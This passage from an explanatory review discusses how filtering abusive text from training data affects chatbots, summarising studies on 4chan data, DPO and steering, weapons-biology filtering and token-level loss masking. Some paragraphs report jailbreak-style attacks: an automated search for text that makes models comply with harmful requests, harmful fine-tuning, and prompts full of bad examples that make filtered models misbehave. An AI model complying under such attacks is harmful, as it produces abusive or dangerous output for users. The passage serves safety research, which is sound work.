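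Filtering dialogue data may not weaken question answering in the same way. The books in these corpora had the highest toxicity scores and some of the best writing. A filter that deletes a whole novel for its violent chapters removes a lot of useful text, whereas a filter for forum threads deletes mostly short messages.

Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising abuse, and Xu and colleagues' classifiers provide some evidence of this. They pretrained the classifiers on unfiltered Reddit threads, then trained them on the same labelled messages as Dinan and colleagues' older BERT classifiers. F1 on messages that people had written to fool a classifier rose from 67.6 to 80.4. Xu and colleagues credit the Reddit pretraining, though the models also differed in other ways. Still, developers who filter a corpus for their chatbot have good reason to keep the raw version for training their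 abuse classifier.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Training on the filtered text improved performance on most tasks but made the models produce more toxic text. Filtering for quality therefore does not replace filtering for abuse. This matters for projects such as LCCC that put most of their effort into judging whether a reply is fluent and relevant.

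### Training on 4chan deliberately

If training on abusive text helps a model recognise abuse, it might also help developers stop the model from producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme hostility. They trained one-billion-parameter models, each on the same amount of clean web text from C4 (about 20 billion tokens), and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

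Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept as a direction in the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*,

where each **v** is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity also makes it stiff.

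In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the rarest patterns were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. The evidence from the billion-parameter models was weaker. Simple classifiers recognised toxic statements more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained without any. The average gain was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points.

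To make the finished models less toxic, the team then tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, DPO, and steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100 on RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text.

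| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
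| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it, but with any of the treatments it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher proportions. With DPO, 10% and 15% were about equally good.

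Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, which makes its results less impressive. Strong steering raised the 10% model's perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare treatments that did similar damage, such as medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean one, which both gave a loss of a little under 2.9. With these treatments, the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

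The DPO results are stronger evidence, because DPO more than halved the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts with almost no increase in loss. Supervised fine-tuning barely benefited from the 4chan text, so a team that only fine-tunes its chatbot on polite conversations, as Xu and colleagues did, has less reason to expect an advantage from including it.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with a program that searches for text that will make a model comply when added to a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% to the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance.

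General ability changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Average scores on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

The study used one model size and one toxic source, and most of the training text was web pages. The models continued prompts and were not tested in conversation with a person who kept insulting them. Li and colleagues warn that developers should find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment. Training data with 10% of its text from 4chan is not necessarily 10% abusive, since some 4chan posts are harmless.

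No dialogue filter removes all abuse, so most filtered Reddit data will still contain some that a model can learn from. If the model will get DPO or similar training afterwards, the results are a reason not to lower the filter's threshold drastically to remove the last traces of abuse from pretraining data, but they give no reason to leave abusive replies in the fine-tuning data, where the model learns how to behave.

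### Why facts are easier to remove than rudeness

Filtering has worked very well for another purpose, which is limiting what language models know about biology relevant to weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data with key terms and then with a BERT-type classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed topics, but filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated questions. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

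O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with attempts to filter out toxic and generally harmful text. They ran new attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that a filtered model didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. A prompt filled with examples of bad behaviour could also make the filtered model misbehave.

They speculate that filtering suits precise knowledge but not general tendencies. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them can't work it out. Rudeness doesn't depend on rare facts. An insult like "My dog could build a straighter one" uses words and grammar that any chatbot needs, and a model can learn contempt from novels, reviews and football reports.

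The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Similarly, a hostile user gives a chatbot insults and a tone to copy, and copying them takes little skill.

This argument fits the evidence from dialogue if "doesn't work" means that filtering can't make a model incapable of abuse. Xu and colleagues' filter still removed almost two thirds of flagged replies in ordinary threads. Developers can expect filtering to reduce accidental rudeness, but those worried about users deliberately provoking the chatbot also need other defences. Many use both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering explicit material from the pretraining text and then training the model separately for safety.

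### Hiding one message from the loss

Filtering can target individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this approach to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. In another, they left the tokens in place for the model to read but excluded them from the training loss.

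Filtering tokens damaged related subjects such as biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also removed medical knowledge far more thoroughly. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

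The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. This seems to contradict the idea that a model must be trained on a subject to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to detect that medical words were unfamiliar. That wouldn't work for abuse, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects removed from their training data. A chatbot trained on few friendly or real insults might have similar difficulty telling them apart.

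Excluding text from the loss is still a promising method for dialogue, even if the medical results don't transfer. Excluding only the word "idiot" wouldn't be enough, since the chatbot would still learn to write "Nobody asked you". But a developer could exclude Pete's whole message, so that the chatbot uses it as context for later replies without being trained to write it. When each training example is a complete conversation, this would also avoid deleting 22 harmless turns to remove one abusive one. Developers who train only on an assistant's replies already treat the user's messages this way.

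Coalson and colleagues go further and train the model to avoid toxic tokens. They use influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributes to a given behaviour, to select up to 2% of tokens. The loss then penalises the model for giving those tokens a high probability:

L = −Σ log p(harmless tokens) + λ Σ log p(toxic tokens),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the billion-parameter model, the share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 59.1% to 6.5%, compared with 35.7% for the Detoxify filter. Implicit toxicity fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on Detoxify as grader. However, perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying the penalty only in later fine-tuning avoided nearly all of that cost and worked almost as well. Nobody in the study tried it on conversations, where a model might learn to avoid a word such as "idiot"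 even when a user asks what it means.

### Large models and unfiltered text

Filtering may do more harm as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. On the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, they compared five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models did best with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better without any filter if they were trained on the sample enough times.

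Larger models seem able to learn from poor text without losing what they learn from good text. They even improved when the researchers added pages with the words shuffled into random order. For the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs.

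The five filters removed foreign-language pages, repetition and other low-quality text, but none targeted abuse. The researchers measured how well the models predicted web pages, without training them further. A model can get better at predicting text and still produce text that is just as rude, because predicting a hostile forum accurately includes predicting its insults.

The result does matter for the harmless conversations that a filter deletes by mistake. Dialogue corpora are small compared with web text, and a developer with a large model may train on the same conversations many times. Mohri and colleagues found that deleted text was most valuable in that situation. This strengthens the case for precise filters and for excluding a single message from the loss instead of discarding the conversation.

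Their explanation of when bad data does harm also suggests why abusive replies need separate treatment. Large models cope with junk that looks different from normal text, since they can learn to handle it separately. They should have more trouble with a wrong answer in a normal setting, such as a page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France. The reply "My dog could build a straighter one" is a similar case, because nothing in Mara's post about her bookshelf signals that an insult will follow. A chatbot that learns from the pair learns to insult someone who has just shown it a photograph.
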